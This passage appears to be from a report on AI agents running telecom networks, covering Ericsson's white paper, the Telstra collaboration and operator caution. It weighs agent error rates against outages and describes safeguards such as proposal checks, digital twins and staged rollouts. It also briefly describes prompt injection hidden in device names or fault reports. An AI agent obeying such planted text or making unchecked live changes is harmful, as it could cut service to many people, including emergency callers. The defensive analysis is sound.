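The 8 wrong findings by Laiq and colleagues' review agents probably each wasted a few minutes of developers' time. An agent that changed live settings with the same error rate would make 8 wrong changes out of 206. One of them might switch off a frequency in 500 cells during a football match. With 300 phones in each cell, 150,000 people could lose service or get a very slow connection, including anyone trying to call an ambulance. Engineers could reverse the setting once they found it, but calls would already have failed, and a half-hour outage would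 use up almost six years of the downtime allowed under "five nines" (99.999%) availability.

Checks before each change reduce the risk. Ericsson's white paper recommends that an agent state its proposed action, the reason for it, and the expected outcome, so that separate software can check the proposal. The operator can first try the change in a digital twin, a simulation of its network. Fixed limits can forbid certain actions, and a person can decide difficult cases.

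These checks would have to be very good. If an agent made 206 changes a day, 8 of them wrong, and the simulation caught nine out of ten errors, almost one error a day would still reach the network. The simulation might also miss precisely the errors that matter, for example because it has no information about the football match either. An operator could limit the damage by making each change in a few cells first, watching them for an hour and automatically reversing the change if service gets worse.

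The white paper describes generative AI as prone to hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, and recommends leaving tasks with strict real-time requirements to dedicated systems. It also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a device name or a note in a fault report. De Looper had criticized Ericsson in June for saying little about safeguards for agents. The white paper followed in July and partly addressed that criticism, but it presents design principles and reports no tests of whether the safeguards work.

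The white paper also claims that agents have the potential to resolve up to 70% of routine network incidents automatically. "Potential" means this may not have happened yet, "up to" gives the best case, and "routine" leaves out the hard incidents. If routine incidents took up 20% of engineers' repair time, automating 70% of them would save 14% of that time. The white paper advises operators to measure their performance before they introduce agents, so they can tell whether anything improved, but it gives no such measurements for the early deployments behind its own claim.

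### Telstra and the question of trust

Ericsson's work with the Australian operator Telstra deals with what an agent needs to know before it may act. Ericsson announced the collaboration in 2025, before the Mistral agreement, and published accounts do not connect the two. The Telstra collaboration includes a laboratory for designing solutions and a series of demonstrations to test them.

The partners want operators to give a network goals, which they call intents, instead of step-by-step instructions. An intent might be to keep the delay for a hospital's video link below 20 milliseconds. To act on it, an agent needs information on which cells serve the hospital, what else depends on them and which changes have caused trouble before. Telstra and Ericsson call the layer that holds this information and reasons about it a knowledge plane.

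Ericsson's *Industry perspective*, a joint paper with Mistral AI, argues that simply adding AI to existing automation will not produce a network that runs itself safely. This is sensible, because an old script may contain the rule "never restart this unit during the day" without the reason, and an agent that has only the script can't tell when the rule matters. But both companies have an interest in the conclusion, and Ericsson sells the software that such a network would need. The paper also reports no trial results.

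Telstra seems well aware of the risks. In TelecomTV's interview *How Telstra and Ericsson are advancing autonomous networks*, a Telstra representative mentioned that language models are probabilistic and that operators need to build trust in every action taken on the network. A year later, RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026) still described operators as moving only gradually from automation to autonomy. The published accounts give no figures for faults avoided, time saved or wrong decisions.

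Other operators have similar worries. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reported in November that operators were pushing ahead with agents while the most capable AI models were exposing new security risks. A cautious operator could start with agents that only recommend changes, and record how often its engineers reject the recommendations. After a few thousand recommendations, it would have an error rate for its own network, which none of the published trials provides.
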